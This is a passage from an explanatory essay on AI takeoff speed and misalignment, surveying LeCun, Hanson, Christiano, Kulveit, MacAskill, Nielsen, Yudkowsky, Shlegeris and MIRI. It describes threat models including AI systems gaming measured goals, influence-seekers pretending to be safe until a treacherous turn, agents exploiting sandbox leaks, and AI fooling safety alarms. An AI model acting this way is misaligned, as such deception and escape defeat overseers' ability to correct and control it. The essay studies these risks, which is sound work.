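LeCun's guarantee covers only what the system predicts and what the guardrail measures. If the world model fails to predict that the child will turn round, or the guardrail's measure of harm leaves out frightening her, the robot can follow its rules and still harm her.

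Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, made a more fundamental objection in 2023. LeCun's cost module contains an *intrinsic cost*, which the designers fix in advance, and a *critic*, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost, much as a chess player can tell that a position is bad without playing the game to the end. The intrinsic cost therefore largely determines what the AI wants. LeCun's paper sketches what it might contain, but Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write one that would make a powerful AI kind or controllable. He regards this as an unsolved technical problem in alignment, and LeCun's safety claims depend on solving it.

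This is hard because the robot has no number for whether the people in the room are better off. A designer can write a rule that adds a penalty when the robot's battery runs low, because the robot can read its battery level. The robot's world model may contain something like the concept of welfare, but in a learned internal form that the designer can't simply look up and put into the rule. If she uses people's smiles or approval instead, she faces the same problem as in Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces. A robot that plans well could find that lying is the easiest way to win approval.

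LeCun had suggested a way round this in the 2019 debate. If an AI became clever enough to foil people's attempts to set its objective, they could build a similarly powerful AI to set the objective for them. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network, the generator, makes fake images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that networks trained as judges tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning, the generator settles on a single kind of image that the discriminator happens to rate highly, instead of learning to make realistic ones.

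A guardrail that stays fixed while the planner improves has the same weakness. A weak planner might search a hundred plans, all of which the guardrail scores correctly. A stronger one might search a billion, including a few harmful plans that the guardrail wrongly scores as safe. If those are also the most efficient ways to do the task, the planner will choose one. So a guardrail could pass every test on weak systems and fail on strong ones, even if no system tried to deceive anyone.

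LeCun admits to *TIME* that somebody has to design the guardrails, but he thinks this is easier than people suppose because it is "somewhat similar to designing laws for people". Lawmakers do write useful laws, but they also leave loopholes and fix them after someone has used them. If guardrails need similar repairs, they too depend on a takeoff slow enough for designers to make them. In a fast takeoff, guardrails would protect people only if the designers got them nearly right the first time.

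None of this makes LeCun's design worse than current ones. A cost function that engineers can read and edit might well be easier to check than learned behavior spread across a language model's billions of parameters. Byrnes himself thinks broadly similar AI could work, and expects it to advance very quickly once it does.

### Hanson's list of assumptions

Hanson returned to the subject in 2023 with a case that resembles LeCun's but relies more on how technologies have usually developed. He considered the scenario in which an AI improves itself, escapes control and kills everyone, and counted the unusual things that would have to happen:

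1. A single advance in AI would have to be enormous, when most technological progress comes in many small steps.
2. It would have to improve the AI's abilities at almost everything, when most advances help with a narrow range of tasks.
3. One project would have to keep the advance to itself for long enough to get far ahead.
4. The AI would have to turn from a tool into an agent that makes plans of its own.
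5. Its values would have to change radically as it grew.
6. Its owners, who have every reason to test and monitor such a profitable system, would have to miss all this.

Hanson thought each of these assumptions unlikely in light of experience, and put the probability of the whole scenario at much less than 1 per cent. The first three imply a fast, local takeoff, and the others imply that the AI is misaligned and cannot be corrected. Like LeCun, he thinks the catastrophe requires both fast takeoff and misalignment.

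The final probability depends heavily on whether the assumptions are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six has a probability of 20 per cent. If they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.2⁶, or less than 0.01 per cent. Now suppose that the first still has a probability of 20 per cent, but each of the others has a probability of 60 per cent if those before it hold. The chance that all six hold is then 0.2 × 0.6⁵, or about 1.6 per cent, which is 243 times as high. There is some reason to expect this kind of dependence, because an enormous advance would probably help with many tasks, and its owners would have little experience of monitoring anything like it.

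Some of the assumptions also seem unnecessary. Yudkowsky doesn't think an AI's values have to change for it to become dangerous, since its makers could get them wrong from the start. And companies now deliberately build and sell AI agents, so the idea of an AI becoming an agent is no longer far-fetched. Hanson's first three assumptions hold up better, and his disagreement with Yudkowsky has always been about them. But they make only the sudden, single-winner version of the catastrophe unlikely, and misalignment could do great damage in other ways.

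### LeCun's view in 2025 and 2026

LeCun has since left Meta and started a company, AMI Labs. If anything, he has grown more confident. In mid-2025 he called Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems", according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. He repeated the charge in an October 2026 interview with *Fortune*. Forlini (2026) gives his position in the headline *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

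"Zero concerns" is hard to reconcile with some of his earlier statements. In 2019 he compared arguing about the risks of autonomous AI, before anyone had a design for it, to arguing about the sex of angels. By that reasoning, it is also too early to be certain that such a system would be safe. His 2023 view that alignment would be manageable, and less difficult than many people claimed, was easier to defend.

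The October interview also covered recent incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what their developers intended. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blamed leaks in sandboxes, the closed-off computer environments in which developers test AI. A leak may well explain how an agent got out, and better sandboxes are a sensible remedy. But it doesn't explain why the agent used the leak, which matters more for misalignment. LeCun could fairly answer that an agent may go through a gap because its task led that way, not because it wished to be free. But Russell's coffee robot is an example of misalignment without any such wish.

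LeCun's confidence also comes from his low opinion of language models. In a public debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, he argued that predicting the next word works because a dictionary is finite, whereas the number of things that could happen next in the physical world is effectively infinite. The Decoder's *The case against predicting tokens to build AGI* reports his comparison of a large language model with a child. The model may learn from about 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has taken in about as much data through her eyes but understands gravity and solid objects far better. Brown pointed out that models can solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data, and saw no sign that progress was levelling off.

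If LeCun is right that language models are a dead end, a takeoff based on them is less likely, but that doesn't by itself show that a takeoff would be slow. Small children are evidence that a far more efficient way of learning exists. If researchers found it, they could immediately run it on the huge stock of chips and data that companies have collected for language models, and AI ability might jump. LeCun's expectation that many groups will get there by small steps does support a slow takeoff.

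LeCun made a similar criticism in his November 2026 reply to Musk, which NDTV quotes. He pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of driving data. He added that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. One user objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and another that driverless cars already carry paying customers.

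LeCun's examples count against the claim that AI has surpassed people at everything. They have less bearing on how fast AI will improve, since an AI could be good at AI research without being able to drive a car or load a dishwasher. A physically clumsy AI would still depend on people to build its chips and power stations, which would slow it down. But it could write code, design experiments and find better ways to train its successors, so a fast takeoff in software could begin long before robots match eight-year-olds at physical tasks.

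## 2019 to 2025: Each danger without the other

LeCun and Hanson argue against a catastrophe that needs both a fast takeoff and a misaligned AI. Doubting either danger is enough to dismiss the worry only if no other kind of catastrophe is possible. Several writers have described disasters that involve just one of the two, and one group describes a disaster that needs neither. Each has to explain why people would fail to correct course, and LeCun would object to that explanation.

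### Systems that pursue what people can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a failure that could unfold over several years, as AI spreads through the economy. He says that AI catastrophe would probably not follow the usual picture, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

It begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that aren't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But trial and error can't help Bob decide whether Alice would make his society better, because the results take years to appear and people may still disagree about them. Machine learning is extremely good at trial and error, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal.

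Suppose a city with 1,000 reported burglaries a year asks an AI system to reduce that number. Extra patrols would cut it to 700. A reporting form that takes three hours to fill in would cut it to 400 without preventing any burglaries. A weak system might find only the patrols, but one that can search through millions of strategies will find the form or something subtler.

People would notice the form and scrap it. Christiano expects repairs like this to work for a while. The city might survey households about how safe they feel, and the system might then learn to make residents feel safer than they are. As the systems become more complex, people can no longer tell what has gone wrong, so they hand the repairs to AI as well and judge those repairs by another measurement. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals oppose any large attempt at reform.

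People may never all agree that the world has gone off course, since they really would be getting richer for a while. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' goals were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Voters might demand reform without knowing what to reform, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

Judging by what he said about Facebook, LeCun would reply that companies change a bad objective once they see its side effects, and that a slow takeoff gives them many chances to do so. He could add that if fairly trustworthy AI systems can help people build more trustworthy ones, the errors might shrink from one generation to the next.

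This reply is strong wherever a slow, expensive check can establish the truth. For example, the city could send investigators to 200 randomly chosen homes to find out how many had been burgled. The reply is weaker where nobody knows what a good check would be. Even a large panel of experts would struggle to judge whether a 4,000-page tax law serves the public. If AI advisers both drafted the law and briefed the panel, another five years might not help much.

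The second half of the post describes a more abrupt ending. Training tries out huge numbers of possible systems and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence for its own sake will also score well if it understands that this is how to get influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. One reason to expect them is that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence. But training changes a system gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right goals before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. If influence-seekers do appear, giving more responsibility to whichever systems seem nice will favor the ones that are best at pretending.

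As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, such systems would behave well for as long as doing so benefited them. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, enough of them might fail together that people couldn't recover. Military leaders might give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. The loss of control would be sudden, but it would result from years of growing dependence on AI and wouldn't require a jump in AI ability.

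According to the post, if engineers promptly fix every small failure, there may never be a medium-sized one. Good engineering could then remove the warning shots that would have persuaded people to pay for a deeper solution, which is particularly awkward for LeCun. He could fairly answer that small failures are informative too, and that airlines learn a great deal from near misses, but this answer works only as long as the system isn't concealing its near misses.

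Like Carlsmith, Christiano thinks a fast takeoff would make all this worse but isn't necessary for it to happen, and he says he is scared even if people have several years. They may not have many more than that, since he told readers he expected AI this dangerous to arrive only shortly before far more dramatic changes, so the decisive period could look brief to an onlooker. His scenario is therefore a good reason to worry about a three-year takeoff, but a weaker reason to worry about a thirty-year one.

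### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which no AI has to seek power. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Labour has received around 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so companies depend on people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers might refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers, which limits the harm it can do.

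Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost all of these roles.
2. Companies and states that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't.
3. Institutions come to depend less on people, who therefore have less power to reward or punish them.
4. The institutions keep pursuing profit, security or popularity, with less and less regard for human welfare.
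5. Power lost in one area makes it harder to keep power in the others, until people can't win any of it back.

Suppose a government gets £70 of every £100 in tax from people's wages. A general strike would soon ruin it, and it has good reason to keep workers healthy and educated. If it gets £5 from wages and £90 from AI companies, it can neglect its citizens with little harm to itself. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil money, which need their citizens less and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

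The obvious remedies may make people more dependent. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then rely on a state that no longer relied on them. Owning shares might not be enough either, since English landowners were rich and powerful at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Early signs could also mislead, because wages in the paper's simplified model rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. By the time people are desperate enough to revolt, an automated police force may be able to predict and prevent a revolt.

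Kulveit and colleagues say that this drift can happen even while every AI system does what its user asked. For example, a bank's AI might find profitable loans and a ministry's AI might collect taxes, while people as a whole still lose control. The paper calls economies and states "misaligned", but it uses the word there for institutions, not AI systems. The scenario therefore requires neither fast takeoff nor misaligned AI, so even the probability that at least one of them occurs does not include it.

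LeCun's best reply is probably to question the first step. If robots are still far from doing what an eight-year-old can do, economies will need people for physical work for a long time, and people who do necessary work can strike. He would presumably also expect laws to adapt, and he favours open-source AI partly because it spreads power. Kulveit and colleagues share some common ground with him, since they suggest developing AI delegates to argue for ordinary people's interests. But the point about robots mostly delays the problem, because LeCun also expects machines to match people in every domain one day. And laws will adapt in people's favour only if lawmakers still have a reason to care what people want.

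In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, develops a fuller objection. He complains that in such scenarios each loss of influence always leads to further losses and never provokes people into fighting back. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a single worldwide drift less likely.

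Jedlička is right that the paper needs a better argument for why people would stay so passive. But he admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the factory owners of 1812 still needed workers afterwards. A strike works best while the employer needs the strikers, so people would have to resist early, but the worst losses come late. Different national paths help only if the careful countries can keep up with the reckless ones. His own forecast is not very comforting either, because he expects serious social conflict instead of a smooth decline.

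It is very unclear how likely this decline is. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability of their own, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50 per cent chance, on top of other AI risks, that humanity gradually cedes control and dies out as a result. That is one person's judgement, and nobody can yet test most of the steps behind it.

### A fast takeoff that goes as intended

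A fast takeoff could even be an advantage if the AI has the right goals. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, thinks the phrase "intelligence explosion" misleads people into picturing a blast. The speed of takeoff is how fast the AI's intelligence grows, which may differ from how fast the world changes. More intelligent systems would act with more information and skill. He concludes that if they have good values and keep them while they improve, a takeoff lasting minutes to days would disrupt the world less than one lasting months or years.

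An AI at about human level might cause a few blackouts if it redesigned a country's electricity grid, while an AI far beyond human level could plan the change without any. In a faster takeoff, AI spends less time near human level, where such mistakes are more likely.

Sarma accepts that a slow takeoff may leave room to intervene if the design is flawed, so whether speed is good depends on how likely the flaw is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a well-designed AI does 10 units of harm in a slow takeoff and none in a fast one. A misaligned AI does 1,000 units in a fast takeoff but only 400 in a slow one, because people sometimes catch it in time. If p is the probability of misalignment, the expected harm is

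fast takeoff: 1,000p
slow takeoff: 10(1 − p) + 400p.

The fast takeoff is better only if p is below about 1.6 per cent. Someone as confident about AI's goals as LeCun could therefore welcome a fast takeoff, if he thought one possible. The argument gives most other people little reason to hurry.

The condition also demands more than alignment in the ordinary sense. An AI that does exactly what its owner intends is aligned in that sense, even if the owner is a tyrant. Sarma means systems that serve human values in general, and he notes that even these can't abolish scarcity. Two people who each want an apple may well fight if there is only one.

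### Obedient AI in dangerous hands

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask what could go wrong if AI obeys its owners and technology advances very quickly. They estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. They argue that once the two totals are similar, AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. A fast takeoff would be an obvious way to start such a decade, but a slower one could also lead to it.

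They illustrate this by imagining the last century with technology and events moving ten times as fast, while people think no faster than before. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

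Some of the dangers in the paper come directly from AI's obedience. A dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who can desert him. With an automated army that always followed his orders, he wouldn't need their support, and the better the engineers had solved alignment, the safer he would be. Other dangers come from what AI could help people build, such as insect-sized armed drones. By the paper's estimate, a single large aircraft hangar could hold one for every person on Earth.

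Rapid growth could also concentrate power without any violence. Suppose two economies follow the same curve, E(t) = e^(t²), and one is a single unit of time ahead. Its size relative to the other is

e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1),

which is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2. With ordinary exponential growth the ratio would stay the same. When growth itself keeps accelerating, a small head start can turn into dominance even if the leader attacks nobody and no AI disobeys.

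MacAskill and Moorhouse think an obedient superintelligence could solve some of these problems, and they expect AI to help with forecasting, checking facts and negotiating treaties. But some of the dangers would arrive before such an AI does, and some of the solutions have to be in place by then. For example, rivals may agree to share power while neither knows who will win, but once one of them has won, it has much less reason to agree.

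LeCun, who already worries about concentrated power, would again recommend open release. That might well help against tyranny, but it could make things worse if the danger comes from small groups that want to cause destruction.

Those groups are central to *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025). Nielsen thinks people argue too much about whether superintelligent AI will escape control, because its power would be dangerous whoever held it. He imagines a doomsday cult member asking an AI for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. Aum Shinrikyo, a real Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, had enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill over four million people, according to a historian he quotes. Its attacks killed dozens. Superintelligent AI might give such groups the competence they have mostly lacked.

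A well-trained AI would refuse the request, but the cultist needs only one that doesn't. Nielsen cites a 2023 experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent a few hundred dollars adapting an open model, which then gave far more help with pandemic viruses. The cultist's use of such a model would be misuse, not misalignment. Nobody knows of a "recipe for ruin", Nielsen's term for a cheap and easily made technology that could kill nearly everyone, and the argument is much weaker if none exists.

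Nielsen himself states the best sceptical reply, which closely resembles LeCun's reasoning about aeroplanes. It holds that people let innovation go ahead and deal with problems as they arise, as they did when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. Governments could control the equipment for making viruses, screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and use AI for defence. Nielsen expects this to work well in the short term, but he doubts that institutions will keep up later and notes that attack is sometimes much easier than defence.

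His example is fire. Anyone can start one for nothing, yet the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion. The example also supports LeCun, because people live with fire and cities rarely burn down. But people developed defences against fire over millennia, and an engineered virus might allow only months. The argument therefore depends partly on speed, even though misaligned AI plays no part in it. The danger would be much smaller with fifty years to prepare, unless no defence could stop the weapon.

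Nielsen also thinks work on alignment speeds AI up. Christiano's training method made chatbots polite enough for the public, which helped ChatGPT succeed, and its success set off a race for investment and talent. Byrnes objected that if one AI ends up running the world, its goals matter most. Nielsen answers that companies will pay for alignment anyway, because customers want AI that behaves. Companies will probably pay to fix the rudeness that customers see, but they have less reason to look for a fault that would show up only in a much more capable system.

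### Which links survive

If even one of these scenarios could happen, catastrophe doesn't always require both fast takeoff and misalignment. The scenarios don't refute the narrower claim that a single AI is unlikely to seize the world suddenly unless it pulls ahead quickly and has goals that give it a reason to try. LeCun's and Hanson's arguments against that kind of takeover are as strong as before, but they offer much less reassurance about a tyrant with an obedient army or institutions that no longer need people.

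These sources give fairly good support to the claim that speed makes misalignment more harmful. Christiano says so directly, and Sarma assumes it when he allows that a slow takeoff may leave time to intervene. But time helps only if people can tell what is going wrong and still have the power to change it. In Christiano's scenario they gradually lose the ability to tell what is going wrong, and in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario they lose the power to change it.

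The scenarios show that either fast takeoff or misalignment can happen without the other. They leave open whether the two share a cause and usually occur together. If they do, signs of one would be a reason to guard against the other.

They also don't rule out that each danger makes the other less likely. Nielsen's point about ChatGPT gives this idea some support, because if better-behaved AI attracts more money, reducing misalignment could speed up AI progress. But his example shows at most that powerful AI may arrive sooner, and an earlier takeoff isn't necessarily a faster one.

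## 2021 to 2025: How much depends on having time to correct errors

A slow takeoff makes misalignment less harmful only if people use the extra time to find and repair bad goals. LeCun trusts engineers to do this, just as they made jet engines safe. Christiano also thinks time would help, but he is much less sure that people would use it well. Yudkowsky expects very little time, and he thinks even ten years wouldn't be enough because nobody can safely run the most important test.

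### A test for slow takeoff

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes this test in its discussion of takeoff speed. World output now grows by 3 or 4 per cent a year and takes about two decades to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 per cent a year.

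Suppose the world produces 100 units in 2030. If it produces 200 in 2034 and 400 in 2035, takeoff is slow by this test. If it produces 113 in 2034 and 226 in 2035, takeoff is fast, because growth was ordinary until output doubled in a single year.

A world can pass the test for a slow takeoff and still change very abruptly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model in which AI can replace human workers completely and its output triples every year. In 2030 AI produces about 1 per cent as much as people do. The figure rises to 4, 11 and 33 per cent over the next three years, then to 100 per cent in 2034 and 300 per cent in 2035. If human output also grows a little, total output doubles between 2030 and 2034 and again in 2035. But in 2032 AI is still only a tenth of the economy, so a parliament that waited until then to take it seriously would have about three years left.

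Christiano expects a slow takeoff because of how investors behave. Before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, somebody can build a slightly worse one that would still be worth a fortune. If a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train one capable of transforming the world. That investment would have brought six months of huge profits, so it is hard to see why nobody would have tried.

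He applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. At some point AI will double the speed of AI research. The speed might double again six months later, and again three months after that. He thinks AI will overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, so its ability should then take roughly a year to double, not a few weeks.

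The takeoff Christiano describes is slow only at the beginning. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the fifth takes about three weeks. A flaw that appears during the first doubling leaves most of a year for repairs, but one that first appears during the fifth leaves hardly any time. Christiano's view is therefore reassuring mainly about flaws that show up early.

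He also makes an exception, saying that a hard takeoff becomes very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day change their minds. This is a problem for anyone who wants to gain time by holding AI back. A pause might give researchers years to work on alignment, but if chips and unused ideas accumulate in the meantime, progress could be faster after the pause ends.

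### Why Yudkowsky expects a break

In September 2021 Yudkowsky replied to the essay almost line by line, then argued with Christiano online for two hours, and they published the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). By then, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano had taken over from Hanson as the leading defender of gradual progress.

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first, but denies that its effects will be only slightly smaller. He reckons that a chimpanzee has at least 95 per cent of what makes a human brain work, yet chimpanzees haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Human brains evolved to chip flint and outwit rivals, but were general enough to design nuclear reactors.

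Christiano answers that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness. Engineers do try to make AI useful, so if general intelligence helps a great deal, they will probably find a weak and clumsy version of it early on. Yudkowsky calls this very plausible but sees no reason why getting from the clumsy version to a dangerous one should take years, especially if its makers give it a hundred times as much computing power. The chimpanzee example shows that a small change in design can have a huge effect, but not how long engineers will take to make that change or how much they will have learned by then.

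He also thinks economic output is the wrong thing to watch. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic. AI could make houses cheaper to build, but in many places the law forbids building them. He therefore expects the economy to grow at a normal rate until an AI is powerful enough to ignore the rules, at which point everyone dies. Christiano replied that factories, solar panels and computers leave plenty of room for growth, and that it would be strange if every country blocked it.

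Yudkowsky is at least right that the test measures adoption as well as ability. AI could improve steadily in laboratories for ten years, while engineers found and fixed its faults, and barely affect world output. If output then jumped, this would count as a fast takeoff under the test, even though there had been plenty of time to correct errors.

Their disagreement about investment is more relevant to whether one developer could surprise the rest. Yudkowsky points out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first atomic pile were odd prototypes on the edge of much larger fields. He argues that somebody might spend a billion dollars on the right approach to AI before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it. Christiano thinks such leaps happen when a large laboratory enters a field that individual programmers used to dominate, as DeepMind did with the board game Go. He expects them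 to be much rarer once an industry has spent trillions of dollars looking for improvements.

Christiano was willing to predict that competitors would erode the chipmaker Nvidia's lead and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Instead, Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world, at least for a time. So a firm can keep a large lead even when its rivals have strong reasons to catch up. But Nvidia sells chips to many AI developers, and its success didn't put any one of them far ahead.

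Yudkowsky's best argument for a break resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing does nothing suspicious, because it would probably get caught. Once it can hide everything, it acts, so its behaviour changes suddenly even though its ability has risen smoothly.

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of the conversation looking for something to bet on and didn't find it. Christiano expected coding assistants to get gradually less bad and their income to perhaps double each year. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be very surprised if they stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano objected that someone who makes no definite predictions can't claim that events have proved him right. That objection is fair, but if both theories predict much the same thing until shortly before the end, years of smooth progress are only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's.

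### Who does the repairs

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that in a fast takeoff, the danger of an AI takeover would never look much more obvious than it did then. Most people therefore wouldn't work on it, and those who were already worried would have to do most of the research.

In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems appear first in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. Companies will want to fix these problems because they make products worse. For example, a company that sells a question-answering AI will naturally use existing AI to help check the next one's answers, and may have two systems argue against each other. Worried researchers should then look for the problems that companies are likely to neglect. Shlegeris fears that companies won't be cautious enough or plan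 far enough ahead.

In a slow takeoff, people have more time to correct each fault, and far more people work on correcting faults. Misalignment in the most powerful systems might therefore become less common as well as less harmful. This helps most with faults that annoy customers and least with those that stay hidden until an AI is very capable.

A simple calculation shows how quickly a delay in making repairs becomes dangerous. It is only an illustration, and the figures are invented. If ability keeps doubling at a steady rate while people diagnose a fault, agree on what to do and carry it out, then

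growth during the delay = 2^(delay / doubling time).

Suppose correcting an error takes 60 days from start to finish. If the system's ability doubles every 120 days, it will be about 1.4 times as capable by the end, and a repair designed for the old system has a reasonable chance of working on the new one. If ability doubles every 10 days, the system will be 64 times as capable, and the repair is much less likely to work.

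Growth during the delay depends only on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time. If AI also helps people find and repair faults, so that the delay falls from 60 days to 5, growth during the delay is back to 1.4 times even with a 10-day doubling. A fast takeoff is much less frightening if correction speeds up too. Some parts of correction probably won't, because a regulator still has to read the report and a board still has to meet. The formula also measures the delay only from when somebody notices the fault. If nobody notices, the fault is never corrected, and a longer doubling time only postpones the trouble.

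### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's main reason for thinking that slowness isn't enough appears in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 post in which he lists reasons to expect catastrophe. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. While AI is too weak to take over, people survive its mistakes and can learn from them.
2. At some point an AI becomes strong enough to take over if it tries.
3. Nobody can safely test what it does with a real opportunity to take over, because failing the test would be the catastrophe.
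4. So methods that people developed on weaker systems have to work the first time on a system of this kind.

He calls this the *first critical try*. None of the steps is about speed. But in *On AGI Ruin*, Mowshowitz points out that Yudkowsky's wider case also depends on other groups being able to build such a system soon after the first group. People then have to succeed both quickly and on the first try, which is much harder than doing either alone. Mowshowitz found this plausible but was far from confident in it. Because the pressure comes from competition, the leading company could feel that it had no time to spare even if takeoff gave people several years.

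The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, made the case again in 2025 in *The Problem*. It puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively, and claims that many of the problems of aligning a superintelligence don't naturally arise in weaker, safer systems. Companies make today's AI behave by repeatedly letting it fail and correcting it. MIRI thinks this changes the AI's surface behaviour without giving it the right goals.

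MIRI thinks there will be little time for practice in any case. Within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest professional Go players to never losing to the best. One system, AlphaGo Zero, went from knowing nothing about the game to surpassing every human in three days. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. An AI learning to run a country couldn't get that much practice in a few days. Even in chess, which also has fixed rules and a clear winner, programs took about forty years to get from competent human play to clear superiority.

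Someone has to be first to run a system that could take over, and no earlier test can exactly reproduce that situation, but it doesn't follow that the attempt will probably fail. In *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, the pessimist says it makes no difference whether the transition takes a day or a decade. The optimist agrees that the risk is real but asks why it should be high, since machine learning works only because what a system learns on some examples usually carries over to others.

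People sometimes succeed at things they couldn't fully rehearse. Nobody had landed on the Moon before Apollo 11 in July 1969, but two months earlier the crew of Apollo 10 had flown a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface, so only the last part of the descent was new. Slow AI progress can help in the same way, by leaving less untested before the first critical try. But the comparison fails in one important respect, because a misaligned AI could pretend to be safe until that try.

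### A few years with near-human AI

In the comments under MIRI's post, Shlegeris objected that it treats the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence as if nothing important would happen in between. If AI about as good as human professionals existed for several years before anything far better, he argued, everyone would see that AI mattered enormously. Researchers could study when misalignment appears and test fixes. They could also use near-human AI for safety research, or give it tasks that they wouldn't trust to a superintelligence. Such AI might itself have bad goals, but people could probably control it.

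Shlegeris thought that a three-year period of this kind would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. He still put the overall risk at about 35 per cent. He asked MIRI only to discuss this period, on which many of its critics base their hopes.

Someone defending MIRI's post agreed that a gradual takeoff would give such work a better chance, but doubted that it changed the conclusion, because every plan for using those years looked far-fetched and the plans would tend to fail together. They also thought a short introduction for the general public didn't need to discuss this. Shlegeris compared that to warning of an invasion on the East Coast when it might just as easily come on the West. The advice to raise a bigger army might be the same, he said, but readers couldn't judge the warning properly.

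Yudkowsky answered with a story about a city that raises a baby dragon, which will one day be strong enough to burn the city down. Whatever its keepers learn from the baby has to hold for the adult, whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade. Raising a hundred dragons with different owners doesn't help either. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* argues that the story assumes the break between weak and strong AI that it is supposed to explain.

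Shlegeris's reply is more useful because it separates the level of ability at which an AI becomes *willing* to take over from the level at which it becomes *able* to, which the story runs together. The danger is greatest when the two levels are close. If an AI becomes willing long before it is able, researchers can study the problem in weak systems that are still bad at hiding it, and see whether changing the training removes the willingness, much as the keepers could breed gentler dragons. If it becomes willing only long after it is able, very capable AIs that aren't plotting against people will have been available to help with the next generation.

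Speed determines how much time passes between AI becoming willing to take over and becoming able to. Suppose the gap is eight doublings. Researchers then have more than two and a half years to work on the problem if each doubling takes 120 days, but only 80 days if each takes 10. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on speed, although it was meant not to. He could still be right if weak systems hide their intentions well, or if the levels at which AI becomes willing and able nearly coincide, but he would need to support that with evidence rather than a story about dragons.

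He did offer a rough calculation. He supposed that two dozen things change between systems that people can safely watch fail and systems whose failure kills them. Weaker systems give some warning of twelve of the changes, and clever researchers foresee another six. The last six surprise the researchers and make a third of their solutions fail, which he concluded would be fatal.

A commenter asked why, if two thirds of the solutions still worked. The answer depends on whether people need all the solutions or only one. Suppose there are five, each with an independent two-thirds chance of still working. If people need all five, their chance of survival is (2/3)⁵, or about 13 per cent. If any one is enough, it is 1 − (1/3)⁵, or more than 99 per cent. The second calculation applies to five alarms, any of which could get the AI switched off. But an AI clever enough to fool one alarm may well be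 able to fool the other four, so the true figure for alarms could be much lower.

The commenters also doubted that so many things would change at once if progress were gradual. Yudkowsky's examples include AI becoming smarter than any one person, AI becoming smarter than humanity as a whole, and each generation of AI writing the next. If these changes came years apart, people could deal with them one at a time. Some of his allies expect several to arrive together, in what they call a *sharp left turn*, but that prediction requires a separate argument.

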